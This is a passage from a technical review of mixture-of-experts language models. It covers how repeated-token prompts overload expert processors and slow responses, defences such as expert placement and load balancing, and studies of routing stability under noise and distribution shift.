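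Expert placement can also remove the delay completely. If two processors each hold four of Mixtral's experts, the load is balanced when the two busy experts are on different processors. Huang and colleagues describe a Mixtral layer where routing was extremely concentrated but caused no delay.

### Measured delays

Huang and colleagues report that, at full intensity on eight processors, repeated-token prompts raised the time to first token (the wait before a model starts to answer) by between 20% for GPT-OSS-20B and 148% for Mixtral-8x7B. The first version of the study measured only the expert part of each layer, using 200 repetitive and 200 ordinary prompts of 20,000 tokens each. The table combines both sets of local measurements with the limit from the formula and with tests on commercial services, all expressed as ratios.

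| Model | Limit on 8 processors | Expert computation time, 8 processors | Time to first token, 8 processors | Time to first token, commercial service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4 | 2.65 | 2.48 | 3.06 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 8 | 1.97 | 1.91 | 1.51 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 | 1.49 | 1.22 | 2.14 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 8 | 1.25 | 1.20 | 2.40 |

The local delays are well below the limits, partly because a layer also spends time on attention, which takes about as long for a repetitive prompt as for an ordinary one of the same length. The expert part typically took more than 60% of a layer's time. If it takes exactly 60% and becomes four times slower, the whole layer takes $0.4 + 0.6 \times 4 = 2.8$ times as long. The delays are also smaller because GPT-OSS-20B picks four experts for each token, and they are rarely all on one processor. Ordinary prompts also load the processors unevenly, so the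 baseline for comparison is already slow.

The slowdown grew with the number of processors. Expert computation in Mixtral-8x7B took 1.49 times as long on two processors, 1.82 times on four and 2.65 times on eight.

For an operator, the practical question is how many users have to wait too long. Huang and colleagues assume that waiting times follow a log-normal distribution and that 99% of requests meet some time limit. If every wait becomes $c$ times as long, the share that still meets the limit is

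$$\Phi\!\left(2.326 - \frac{\ln c}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ describes how widely waiting times vary. With $c = 2.48$, the share falls to 86.4% for one real set of request lengths ($\sigma = 0.74$) and 96.2% for a more varied one ($\sigma = 1.65$). This is a pessimistic calculation, because it assumes that every request slows down by the same factor.

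### The commercial services

The commercial tests used 100 prompts of each kind per service. Each ratio in the table is the lower end of a 95% confidence interval, so the average slowdown was larger. For Mixtral-8x7B, the average waits were 25.8 and 5.3 seconds, a ratio of almost 5.

For every model except Llama-4-Scout, the commercial ratios in the table exceed those measured locally on eight processors. The gap is widest for Kimi-Linear. Its expert computation took 7% longer on eight local processors, but the commercial service took at least 4.7 times as long to start answering. Huang and colleagues conclude that the services probably spread the experts over more processors. This fits the formula, but nobody outside the companies knows what hardware and software handled the prompts. Queues or an unrelated feature of the serving software could also contribute.

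Dense models serve as a control because they have no router. The ratio was 0.64 for Qwen3-14B and 1.16 for Llama-3-8B, but at least 1.5 for every known MoE model, which supports routing as a cause. However, 1.16 is the lower end of an interval, so the slowdown in Llama-3-8B was probably real, and routing can't explain it.

This weakens the researchers' inference that three ChatGPT models with undisclosed designs, which had ratios of 1.77 to 2.97, are MoE models. The inference may well be right, but two dense services are too few to show how much the ratio varies for other reasons.

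### The coverage score

Huang and colleagues also simulated many other arrangements of processors, using only the router's choices, and summarised the results in a coverage score. For each processor, they averaged the share of the prompt's tokens that each of its experts received. They then took the highest of these averages in each layer and averaged those values over layers and over the repeated tokens in the vocabulary.

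With 16 to 64 processors, models with many experts had lower scores, and the researchers conclude that these models resist the effect better. Part of the difference is built into the score. A processor with $N/D$ experts can't receive more than $k$ assignments per token, so the score can't exceed

$$\frac{\min(k,\, N/D)}{N/D}$$

Qwen3-Next picks ten of its 512 experts. With 16 processors, each processor holds 32 experts, so the score can't exceed 10/32, or 0.31, however concentrated the routing is. Mixtral's score can reach 1 on eight processors. Yet the largest possible overload is greater for Qwen3-Next in this arrangement, at 16 times an even share, than for Mixtral, at 4 times.

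Multiplying the score by $N/k$ removes the problem and gives the busiest processor's load relative to an even share. A score of 0.15 for Qwen3-30B-A3B on eight processors becomes $0.15 \times 128/8 = 2.4$. The local delays suggest that models with many experts do slow down less on eight processors, but the raw scores exaggerate their advantage.

The scores can also be used to test the claim in the study's abstract that all tokens go to the same experts. If this were exactly true and the chosen experts were on random processors, Mixtral on four processors would score 0.57 on average. Its two busy experts would share a processor with probability 1/7, giving a score of 1, and the score would otherwise be 0.5. The measured score was 0.56. The same calculation for Qwen3-30B-A3B on 64 processors gives 0.60, and the measured score was 0.59. Routing in these two models therefore seems to be almost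 completely concentrated. It was probably less concentrated in GPT-OSS-20B, which scored 0.55 on 16 processors, where complete concentration would give 0.60.

### Placing the attractors apart

If most runs of repeated tokens go to the same few experts, an operator can put those experts on different processors. Huang and colleagues ranked each layer's experts by how many repeated tokens they receive. They then went down the ranking and assigned each expert to the processor with the lowest repeated-token total so far, among those that still had room.

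They compared this with EPLB, a load balancer from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that rearranges experts according to recent traffic. In one test, EPLB used traffic from ordinary conversations only, and in another, the traffic also included repetitive prompts. The table shows the busiest processor's load relative to an even share, converted from their scores.

| Model and number of processors | EPLB, ordinary traffic | EPLB, mixed traffic | Attractors placed apart | Best possible |
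|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B, 4 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 8 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 64 | 9.4 | 8.3 | 8.0 | 8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, 8 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Llama-4-Scout, 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |

The last column assumes that every token goes to the same $k$ experts and that each expert exists only once. Each of these experts then has to process every token. Even if an expert is alone on its processor, that processor carries $D/k$ times an even share of the load when there are at least $k$ processors. Spreading the attractors across processors comes close to this limit in every row, so a better arrangement would hardly help. This defence works well for Qwen3-30B-A3B on eight processors but does nothing for Llama-4-Scout, which picks only one expert per token. Huang and colleagues call it a partial remedy.

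They also considered filtering prompts by perplexity, a measure of how hard text is to predict. It is 1 when a model predicts every token with certainty. At 2,048 tokens, average perplexity was 10.4 for natural text, 4.0 for computer code and 1.08 for repeated tokens. The researchers think a filter would reject too much legitimate code, but they published only averages, which don't show how much the groups overlap. A filter would also need a second model to read every prompt, which would add to the delay.

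These figures also show why "out-of-distribution" is a misleading label for a long run. People rarely write such text, but once a run has started, the rest is among the easiest text to predict.

### Uneven loads from ordinary text

Repetition exaggerates an imbalance that ordinary text already causes. *CRAFT* (2026) attributes overloaded experts partly to the few words that are extremely common in any language. Nguyen and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B across eight processors on mathematics conversations. In the most imbalanced layer, one processor received 30–35% of the load, instead of the 12.5% an even split would give.

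Li, Wang and So (2026), in *A Per-Step Load-Balancing Engine for Expert-Parallel MoE Serving*, recorded how Qwen3-30B-A3B routed ordinary text while generating answers. The busiest processor had 2.4 times the average load with 16 processors and 4.2 times with 64. The corresponding figures for repeated tokens in the EPLB test are 4.0 and 9.4. The comparison is rough because the expert placements differed, and because the model processes only a few tokens at once during generation, which makes the load less even. It suggests that a long run of repeated tokens roughly doubles an existing overload.

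Periodic rearrangement can't keep up with such changes. Li and colleagues report that DeepSeek adjusts its expert placement every ten minutes for the processors that read prompts, while routing changes at every step of generation. On 64 processors, a placement fitted to average traffic did slightly worse than the default.

Newer systems balance the load within each step. They keep copies of busy experts on several processors and use the current load to choose which copy handles each token. Li and colleagues found that reusing one step's division of work in the next step loses 62–92% of the benefit. LMSYS's *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB* (2026) describes such a method for SGLang, a program for serving models. The method raised DeepSeek-V3's throughput by 0.8–7.3% on ordinary benchmark questions, but lowered it by 1.0–1.6% when there were no copies to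 choose from.

This would help with a long run only if the attractors had copies, and it may not be possible to tell from ordinary traffic which experts need them. Nguyen and colleagues' method avoids this problem by sending an overloaded expert's weights to idle processors when needed. When they simulated a layer in which 95% of tokens went to one expert, standard expert parallelism was 4.6 times slower than with an even load, and their method recovered most of the lost time. Open Source For You's *Moonshot AI Open Sources MoonEP Parallelism Library* reports that MoonEP, which the developer of Kimi K3 released on 29 July 2026, gives every processor a predictable workload however uneven the routing is.

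None of these methods changes the router's choices. Copies of an expert have the same weights, so a token gets the same result from any of them. Routing for a repetitive prompt can therefore stay as concentrated as before while most of the delay disappears.

### Shared routes without repeated tokens

Prompts can use the same experts without repeating anything. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* compares a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic questions, with a passage about the history of Wimbledon. The deeper layers of gpt-oss-20b used nearly the same experts to read both texts. Once the model began to answer the question, its expert use diverged from that for the passage.

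To test how general this was, the researchers kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, choosing the 12 used most on a single handwritten paragraph. The model's prediction loss rose by less than 10% on prompts about four different topics, but much more on text that included an answer. The other 20 experts in each layer evidently matter for writing answers, though they contribute little to reading a prompt.

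The researchers suspect that the overlap occurs because gpt-oss starts its reasoning in much the same way each time, often with "We need to". The last layers may already be preparing these words while the model processes the prompt. In support of this, the overlap shrank when the researchers removed the chat template, the markers that software puts around a user's message, and it was absent in ERNIE-4.5, a model that doesn't reason before it answers.

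In the other models, repetition made unrelated prompts use the same experts, but similar hidden states alone did not. The researchers repeated whole passages of mathematics and web text up to 12 times. With each increase, expert use for the two kinds of text became more alike, approaching the similarity normally found between two passages of the same kind. They attribute this to a direction shared by all the hidden states, which repetition strengthens until it dominates the router's scores.

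That may also be why runs of different tokens end up at the same attractors, but the two studies measured different things. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* compares how often each expert runs in one text with how often it runs in another, while Huang and colleagues measured concentration within a single prompt. Two texts that both use all 128 experts equally would be perfectly similar by the first measure, although routing is not concentrated in either.

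Load balancing in training may explain why similar hidden states are not enough to concentrate routing. In gpt-oss-20b, trained with a load-balancing loss, the hidden states of a text's tokens became more alike with depth, but after layer 11 the router's scores didn't. The router had learned to give little weight to the direction the hidden states shared. Models trained without that loss didn't suppress this direction, so load balancing can't be the whole explanation.

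Only one small test directly examined what the models wrote after repeated input. The researchers gave an instruction-tuned model two passages, each repeated 1, 4, 16 or 32 times, and sampled continuations. The two passages still led to different text, even though repetition had made their expert use more alike. However, the sampling lost its randomness. In the published examples, each passage's continuation changed between one copy and four, then stayed the same at 16 and 32. Copying heads could produce this in a dense model too, so it doesn't show that the change in routing affected the output.

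## How stable routing is under noise and distribution shift

Researchers need to measure separately whether noise or unfamiliar text changes the router's choice of experts, whether the new choices are worse, and whether accuracy falls. In experiments, the choices change readily under strong noise and when the style of the text changes. For difficult tokens, the router's usual choice is often no better than the alternatives, so a different choice isn't necessarily worse. MoE models have generally kept their accuracy at least as well as comparable dense models, but few experiments have measured routing and accuracy on the same inputs.

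### Noise in the hidden state

Li and Wicker (2026), in *Variational Routing*, tested Granite-MoE-3B, an IBM model with 32 layers that picks eight of 40 experts for each token. They fine-tuned it on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions. They then added random noise to the hidden states just before the attention step of one layer, and compared the experts the layer picked with and without the noise. They tested each layer separately so that noise added to earlier layers couldn't affect its result.

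Their measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If one of eight experts changes, the two sets share seven of nine distinct experts, so the similarity is 0.78. If two change, the similarity is 0.6.

The similarity fell sharply once the noise reached 0.5% of the average length of a hidden state. That percentage is the standard deviation for each coordinate. Granite's hidden states have 1,536 coordinates, so the whole noise vector, which Li and Wicker call minute, is $\sqrt{1536}$, or about 39, times as long as the percentage suggests. At the 1% setting that they used for their closer analysis, it is about 39% as long as an average hidden state. Each router score changes much less, because only the part of the noise along an expert's row of weights affects that expert's score. Leaving aside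 the attention step in between, that part is typically about 1% of the hidden state's length.

They also tested Qwen1.5-MoE, which picks four of 60 experts. The second column below assumes that they scaled the noise in the same way.

| Noise per coordinate | Length of the whole noise vector | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 0.938 |
| 0.2% | 9% | 0.924 |
| 0.5% | 23% | 0.614 |
| 1% | 45% | 0.532 |

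Swapping one expert out of four gives a similarity of 0.6, so at 0.5% noise a typical token had about one of its four experts replaced. Two random sets of four would score about 0.04. Even the strongest noise in the table left most of the selected experts unchanged.

In Granite, the least stable layers at 1% noise were 0–1, 5–8, 19–20 and 28–31, counting from 0. Li and Wicker attribute the instability of layers 0 and 1 to the token vectors still being raw. Their suggestion that the other layers are transition points in the network is a guess. The pattern may also depend on how they scaled the noise. Hidden states usually grow with depth, so noise scaled to a single average for the whole model would be stronger relative to the hidden states in the early layers.

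To test whether choosing different experts harms performance, the researchers replaced top-$k$ selection in one layer at a time with a random draw that favoured high-scoring experts. This reduced accuracy significantly in either of the first two layers. In middle and later layers, a mild version of the random draw left accuracy about the same and improved calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Layers 0 and 1 are therefore unstable and sensitive to the choice of expert, while layers such as 5–8 seem to tolerate some variation.

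Li and Wicker then trained a steadier router. It draws 35 random variations of the scores from a learned distribution, averages the resulting probabilities and picks the top experts from the average. In Qwen1.5-MoE, this raised the similarity at the strongest noise in the table from 0.532 to 0.612, a gain of 15%, less than the 38% stated in the abstract. Without noise, accuracy on OpenBookQA barely changed, from 80.4% to 80.2%, while the calibration error fell from 0.127 to 0.014. The main benefit was therefore better calibration. These figures don't show whether steadier routes protect accuracy when the input is noisy.

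### Restyled sentences

Random noise carries no meaning, so it shouldn't change which experts a good router chooses, but new wording may need different experts. In an early study, *MoE-RBench*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned small models to judge whether film reviews were positive, then tested them on ten altered versions of the reviews. One version had general text edits, another had Shakespearean words swapped in, and the other eight were paraphrases in the style of tweets, Shakespeare, the Bible or poetry.

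MoLM-350M-K2 is a 24-layer model that picks two of 32 experts. The average distance between its routing on the altered reviews and its routing on the originals was 26 in layer 0, 526 in layer 4, 1,058 in layer 8, 463 in layer 20 and 18 in the last layer. The distance was larger for the more heavily altered paraphrases.

Chen and colleagues interpret this as useful adaptation. On their account, the first and last layers handle the core information, which mostly survives a change of style, while the middle layers use different experts for the unfamiliar wording, an adjustment a dense model can't make.

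The measurements fit this account but don't test it. The researchers describe the distance as the number of tokens that took a different route, but a paraphrase's tokens don't match the original's one to one, so the measure probably compares how many tokens each expert received. If so, a layer that always uses its experts in the same proportions would show a small distance even if many individual tokens changed experts. Some of the rerouting must also come from the new words themselves. A direct test would force the model to process the altered reviews with experts typical of the original style and check whether accuracy falls.

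MoE models have a slight advantage in accuracy. The table compares three of them with dense models that use a similar amount of computation, and averages the results over the ten altered versions.

| Model | Original reviews | Altered reviews | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base (dense) | 93.8% | 88.8% | 5.0 |
| Switch-base (MoE) | 94.5% | 90.2% | 4.3 |
| Pythia-410M (dense) | 92.4% | 87.0% | 5.4 |
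| MoLM-350M-K2 (MoE) | 94.4% | 89.4% | 5.0 |
| OpenLlama-3B (dense) | 96.8% | 90.8% | 6.0 |
| LlamaMoE-3B-K2 (MoE) | 96.6% | 91.1% | 5.5 |

Each MoE model lost 0.4 to 0.8 points less than its dense partner. This is evidence against rerouting being a serious failure here. It is weak evidence for adaptation, because the MoE models also have more total parameters and some pairs differ in how they were built.

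### Comparing a route with its alternatives

If the original route was poor, a change of route may do no harm or may even help. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, tested how good the original routes are. They had models solve problems and kept only solutions with a correct final answer. Then they went through each solution token by token:

1. At one layer, they took the 32 experts with the highest scores for the token.
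2. They added random numbers to those scores and picked the top $k$, which gave an alternative route that needs the same amount of computation. They did this 32 times.
3. For each alternative, they recalculated the experts' weights in the mixture and ran the rest of the model unchanged.
4. They recorded the probability that each route gave to the next token of the correct solution.

They grouped tokens by the average of this probability over the alternative routes. For the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, on the hardest level of the MATH problems, they found:

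| | Confident (above 90%) | Ambiguous (50–90%) | Fragile (50% or less) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| Router's own route was the best of 33 | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Probability under the router's own route | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% |
| Probability under the best route | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% |

The router often chose the best route for confident tokens, though nearly every route worked for them. It almost never did so for fragile tokens, where the best alternative raised the probability by 20.4 points. This gain was smaller in earlier layers, at 11.4 points in the first layer and 12.8 in the middle one. In the last layers of GPT-OSS-20B, OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, it was 11.8, 20.8 and 24.9 points respectively.

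These gaps overstate how much a better router could gain. If all 33 routes were equally good on average, each would be the best 3% of the time, and the best one would still look much better than the rest. The random alternatives also scatter around the router's choice, so that choice tends to rank in the middle and seldom at the top. It was among the ten best routes for 36.7% of fragile tokens, slightly more than the 30% expected by chance. Finding the best route also required knowing the next token in advance, and that token may have been one of several acceptable ones, such as "so" where "therefore" would have worked equally well. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may exaggerate the room for improvement when the model picked its token by chance.

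The probability under the router's own route stayed close to the average over the alternatives, so on hard tokens the router's first choice was about as good as a random pick from its leading candidates. This supports the finding that routing is uninformative on such tokens, but not that it is harmful.

### Why training gives little guidance on hard tokens

Yoon and colleagues trace the problem to the way routers learn. In a model that rescales the chosen experts' weights, the gradient of the prediction loss $C$ with respect to expert $j$'s score $s_j$ is

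$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_j} = \begin{cases} g_j\, \nabla_h C \cdot \big(E_j(x) - h\big) & \text{if expert } j \text{ ran} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $g_j$ is the expert's weight in the mixture, $E_j(x)$ its output and $h$ the mixture's output. If moving the mixture towards expert $j$'s output would reduce the loss, training raises that expert's score. An expert that didn't run gives no such information, even if it would have predicted the token perfectly. Load balancing can cause more experts to run over the course of training, but it reacts to their overall use and not to how well they would have served a particular token.

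To test whether a router can learn to choose better routes, the researchers retrained only the last layer's router, which holds less than 0.001% of the model's parameters. Using about 2,000 correct solutions, they sampled alternative routes at tokens the model predicted poorly and trained the router to prefer the best one. This slightly raised both Qwen3-30B-A3B's and GPT-OSS-20B's chances of solving a competition mathematics problem in at least one of several attempts.

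The gain shows that changing one router can improve results without changing the experts. It is less clear that the router learned to handle fragile tokens. On the same solutions, the share of fragile tokens for which its route was the best rose from 0.6% to 1.9%, but the average probability it gave to fragile tokens fell from 37.5% to 35.0%. The fragile groups before and after the update don't contain exactly the same tokens, which may explain part of the fall. Comparing this update with another equally small one, trained on the same solutions, would show how much of the gain depends on routing.

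These results all concern difficulty rather than unfamiliarity, because the mathematics problems are hard but use ordinary wording, and the model wrote the solutions itself. The results suggest that hard tokens in unfamiliar text might also get poor routes, but they don't show that unfamiliarity itself causes poor routing.

### When specialised experts help or hurt

*Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* (Sun, Nittala and Burkholz, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how routing errors can turn an advantage of MoE models into a weakness. The mathematical model divides inputs into blocks of features. Only one block of each input carries a signal, but all of them contain noise. A dense linear model uses every block, including all the noise. Each expert uses only its own block, so correct routing excludes the noise in the others. The dense model and the MoE have the same total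 number of parameters.

Suppose block $i$ carries the signal with probability $p_i$, its signal has covariance $C_i$, the true weights are $\beta_i$ and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. The lowest achievable average squared errors are

$$R_{\text{experts}} = \sum_i p_i\,\sigma^2\, \beta_i^\top C_i\,(C_i + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\beta_i$$

$$R_{\text{dense}} = \sum_i p_i\,\sigma^2\, \beta_i^\top C_i\,(p_i C_i + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\beta_i$$

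The only difference is the extra $p_i$ inside the second inverse. Since $p_i$ is at most 1, the dense model's error is at least as large as the experts'.

In one example, two equally common blocks have one feature each, with a true weight of 1. Signal and noise both have variance 1. The best expert multiplies its feature by 1/2, and the best dense model multiplies each feature by 1/3. Always answering 0 would give an error of 1. The table shows the errors when conditions change after training.

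| Test condition | Experts | Dense model |
|---|---|---|
| Same noise, correct expert | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Noise variance 2, correct expert | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Noise variance 10, correct expert | 2.75 | 2.67 |
| Unrelated signal of double strength in the other block, wrong expert | 2.25 | 1.11 |

In the last row, the unrelated signal sends the input to the wrong expert, whose output depends on that signal and not on the real one. The unrelated signal also affects the dense model, but that model still uses the real signal. In the third row, routing is correct, but very strong noise can still hurt an expert more than the dense model because the expert relies more heavily on its feature. According to Sun and colleagues, correctly routed experts stay ahead of the dense model as the noise grows if the signal's variance is more than four times that of the training noise in every direction of a block.

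They also prove that a router can learn to choose almost perfectly when the blocks are well separated. In a simulation, they blurred the blocks into one another and the experts kept their advantage. But the researchers supplied the correct expert for every input, so the simulation doesn't show what happens when blurred blocks cause routing errors.

Tests on real networks have given mixed results. Sun and colleagues trained simple classifiers on hidden states from T5-small, a small language model, and added strong noise. On three of four tasks, classifiers with experts lost less performance than three kinds of dense classifier. On the fourth, sorting news by topic, the classifiers with experts lost 7.75%, while the best dense classifier lost 3.92%.

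A comparison of image models found a larger difference, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the experts because the models received images at different resolutions. At the highest noise level, an MoE model classified 59.7% of images correctly and a dense model 46.6%, although they were almost equal on clean images. The MoE model received images of 384 by 384 pixels and the dense model images of 224 by 224, and the higher resolution may itself have helped against noise.

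### Why some changes of expert are harmless

In Sun and colleagues' theory, a wrong expert is costly because each expert knows only its own block. Experts in trained models can overlap. An earlier paper, Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues (2022), *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts*, shows why overlap matters. It analyses a mixture in which all experts run and the router sets their weights. With two experts at equal weight, routing makes the output more sensitive to the input by up to

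$$\tfrac{1}{4}\,\big|f_1(x) - f_2(x)\big|\,\|s_1 - s_2\|$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the experts' outputs and $s_1$ and $s_2$ their rows of router weights. If the experts give nearly the same output for inputs they share equally, a shift of weight from one to the other does little. If their outputs differ greatly, a tiny change in the input can have a large effect.

Puigcerver and colleagues attacked image models with small pixel changes calculated to cause mistakes. The attacks very often changed the choice of experts, but the MoE models withstood them better than dense models using the same amount of compute. The researchers conclude that the experts are highly redundant. The comparison is of overall accuracy, so some images may still have lost their correct labels when their routes changed.

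The redundancy has limits, at least in language models. Teng and colleagues replaced each token's best experts in a trained model with experts from the middle of the router's ranking. The average prediction loss rose from 3.19 to 7.25, so the correct next token was typically about 58 times less probable. Small disturbances may do less harm because they usually swap experts that the router scored almost equally, and these may well do similar work. Forcing every token to use middle-ranked experts removes most of what the router has learned. The number of changed experts is therefore a poor measure of harm unless we also know how far down the ranking the new ones were.

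### Training experts for imperfect routing

One remedy is to assume that routers will make mistakes and limit the harm. Ordinary load balancing seems to help a little. When Chen and colleagues kept a small load-balancing penalty while fine-tuning MoLM-350M-K2 to judge how pairs of sentences relate, its accuracy on unfamiliar data sets rose from 45.2% to 47.3%. They suggest that using the experts more evenly makes each one competent at more things.

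Teng and colleagues address competence directly with distributionally robust training, a type of training that gives extra weight to the groups on which a model does worst. Here the groups are the experts in each layer. For each token that passes through an expert, the method multiplies the token's loss by the expert's share of the mixture and by the length of its output. Averaging over the batch gives the loss $\ell_i$ attributed to expert $i$. Training then minimises $\sum_i \mu_i \ell_i$, summed over layers, and updates the weights $\mu_i$ by

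$$\mu \leftarrow \text{softmax}(\mu + \eta\,\hat{\ell}\,)$$

where $\hat{\ell}$ is a running average of the attributed losses and $\eta$ sets the strength. Experts with a high attributed loss receive more weight. The routing rule stays the same, and so does the amount of computation in use.

The method raised the average score on seven tasks from 0.540 to 0.552 in a model with 746 million parameters, and from 0.663 to 0.677 in one with 10.3 billion. In one of two further robustness tests on trained models, forcing the model to use its middle-ranked experts raised the loss from 3.18 to 7.07. That increase was 4.3% smaller than under ordinary training, a real but minor gain, and the model still mostly failed.

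The other test used 60,000 examples from six families of benchmarks that were absent from training. The method narrowed the range of losses across experts by 7.0%, so the experts became more alike in quality, but the average loss rose slightly, from 3.151 to 3.157.

It is also uncertain how much the extra weight on struggling experts contributed. In the larger model, with $\eta = 0.01$, one expert's attributed loss would have to exceed another's by nearly 70 for its weight to settle at twice the other's. Unless expert outputs are very large, the weights stay close to equal. In the smaller model, the method of attributing losses made a clear difference. The average score on five tasks was 0.610 with ordinary training, 0.614 when attribution used only the expert's share of the mixture, and 0.626 when it also used the magnitude of the expert's output.

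### Using more experts for uncertain tokens

Another remedy varies how many experts each token uses. In *Spend Experts Where You Are Unsure*, Saliencro, Desai and colleagues (2026) add experts in order of router probability, highest first, until the probabilities add up to at least a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, a token with probabilities 0.55, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.10 gets two experts, and one with 0.30, 0.28, 0.22 and 0.20 gets three. If the chosen experts' outputs disagree strongly, the model can add up to two more. The researchers set the threshold so that the average number of experts per token matches a fixed budget, here four out of 16.

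They pooled results from tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics and code:

| Method | Ordinary inputs | Shifted inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Always four experts | 52.8% | 50.3% |
| Four on average, more when uncertain | 53.7% | 53.1% |

Under the shift, the fixed method lost 2.5 points and the adaptive one lost 0.6. Randomly varying the number of experts scored 52.1% on ordinary inputs, less than always using four, so the adaptive method's benefit depends on where it adds experts.

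Saliencro and colleagues say the result occurs because shifted inputs flatten the router's probabilities, which makes the method add experts. But they describe the shifted inputs as harder or more ambiguous, and in one place as "harder-and-flatter", so the flattening may partly result from how they chose the inputs. They also kept the average on the shifted inputs at the usual four experts, so the gain must come from giving some shifted inputs more experts and others fewer.

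The experts in this study are small trainable additions to two dense models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The rest of each model runs for every token regardless of routing. Adding or removing an expert could have a larger effect in a full MoE model, where experts make up most of the network.

### Lower confidence and higher concentration

The claim that unfamiliar inputs flatten routing is compatible with the finding by Huang and colleagues that repetition concentrates it. Within one prompt, a router can be less confident about each token and still send more of the tokens to the same experts.

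The inputs also differ, since a set of medical questions contains many different words that can go to many different experts, unlike a long run of one token. Li and Wicker give some independent evidence that such questions flatten routing. After fine-tuning Granite on school science, they compared the entropy of its routing probabilities on familiar and unfamiliar questions. Routing was flatter for a random law question than for a random familiar one about 68% of the time, and for an easy science question from another source 61% of the time. Chance would be 50%, so the tendency is real but weak.

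Bandarkar and colleagues found that router confidence rises more steeply with depth for non-English text than for English, so the pattern isn't universal either. Unfamiliar text can therefore make a router more or less confident, depending on the kind of text and the layer.

If a repetitive prompt combines flat scores with high concentration, its routing could be both uniform and fragile, because the copies have similar hidden states and one small disturbance could move most of them to a different expert at once. Huang and colleagues measured only the load, and Li and Wicker didn't test repetitive prompts, so this remains a prediction.

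### Shifts that these experiments leave out

The text shifts in these studies are mild compared with the inputs that cause the strangest behaviour. They include restyled film reviews, questions from other subjects and harder problems, nearly all in readable English. None of the studies tests how stable or how good the routes are for long runs of one token, glitch tokens, random strings, very long prompts, or conversations in which a user makes the same kind of request a hundred times. Bandarkar and colleagues measured which experts run for other languages, but judging whether those experts are a good choice would require comparing them with alternative routes.

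Even for mild shifts, the evidence is split across studies of different models. Chen and colleagues measured route changes and accuracy but not the quality of the new routes. Yoon and colleagues measured route quality on ordinary text, and Teng and colleagues measured prediction loss on unfamiliar text without tracking which tokens changed experts. Applying Yoon's method to the same questions in familiar and unfamiliar wording could connect these findings. If the router's choices were worse relative to the alternatives in the unfamiliar version, that would be evidence that the shift caused misrouting. If the experts changed but the choices compared just as well with the alternatives, Chen's interpretation of the change as adaptation would be more plausible.

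## Whether a changed route changes what the model says

When a prompt sends tokens to different experts and the model's output changes, the routing may not be the cause. Experiments that alter only the route have changed next-token probabilities in several MoE models and, in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the format of the text. The evidence that routing controls what a text is about is much weaker, and tests on refusals haven't separated the effect of routing from other causes.

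### Separating the route from the hidden state

The router chooses experts based on a token's hidden state, so an input that changes the route must also change that state. The changed state can alter the answer regardless of which experts run. To separate the two effects, an experiment has to change either the route or the hidden state and hold the other fixed.

Statistics about expert use are a poor substitute for such experiments. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested four statistics, including how often an expert runs and how large its output is. At 200 token positions in each of five layers, they removed the active expert that ranked highest on a statistic, then the one that ranked lowest, and compared how much each removal damaged the model's prediction. None of the statistics reliably predicted the damage in any of the three models tested.

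A changed route can have little effect on the output partly because experts are redundant. When Engmann and colleagues removed the seven highest-weighted of the eight running experts from one early or middle layer of OLMoE, the average prediction loss rose by less than 0.083, which makes the correct token about 8% less probable. The same removal in the last layer raised the loss by 0.431, making the correct token 35% less probable. Replacing an expert with a badly chosen one could do more harm than removing it.

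### How much of a natural change comes from routing

Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026), in *Routing Divergence Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Influence in Same-Weight MoE Self-Distillation*, separated the two effects for a real change of prompt. They gave seven models 200 medical questions and 200 mathematics problems, each with and without a worked example in front. The question's words are the same in both runs, so each of its tokens has a hidden state $h$ and expert weights $g_j$ without the example, and $h'$ and $g'_j$ with it. The change in an MoE layer's output is exactly

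$$\underbrace{\sum_j (g'_j - g_j)\,E_j(h)}_{\text{routing term}} + \underbrace{\sum_j g'_j\,\big(E_j(h') - E_j(h)\big)}_{\text{content term}}$$

where an expert that doesn't run has weight 0. Suppose two experts have weights 0.6 and 0.4 and outputs 10 and 5, for a total of 8. With the example, the weights become 0.5 and 0.5 and the outputs 12 and 6, for a total of 9. The routing term is −0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = −0.5, and the content term is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5.

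The content term was 1.6 to 4.1 times as large as the routing term in the seven models. The routing term was 9–14% of the layer's output but only 2–6% of the hidden state that the model adds this output to. Qwen3-30B-A3B had one of the largest routing terms relative to the layer's output but the smallest relative to the hidden state, because each of its MoE layers adds comparatively little to the hidden state.

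Caruzzo and colleagues tested whether the routing term affects predictions by adding it alone to every MoE layer of OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. This changed the most probable next token at 3.1–4.0% of positions, 40–45% as often as including the worked example in the prompt did. Random vectors of the same length caused 58–74% as many changes as the routing term. Much of the routing term's effect therefore comes from the size of the disturbance, regardless of its direction. Direction mattered far more for the content term, which had 5.6 to 80 times the effect of a random vector of its own length.

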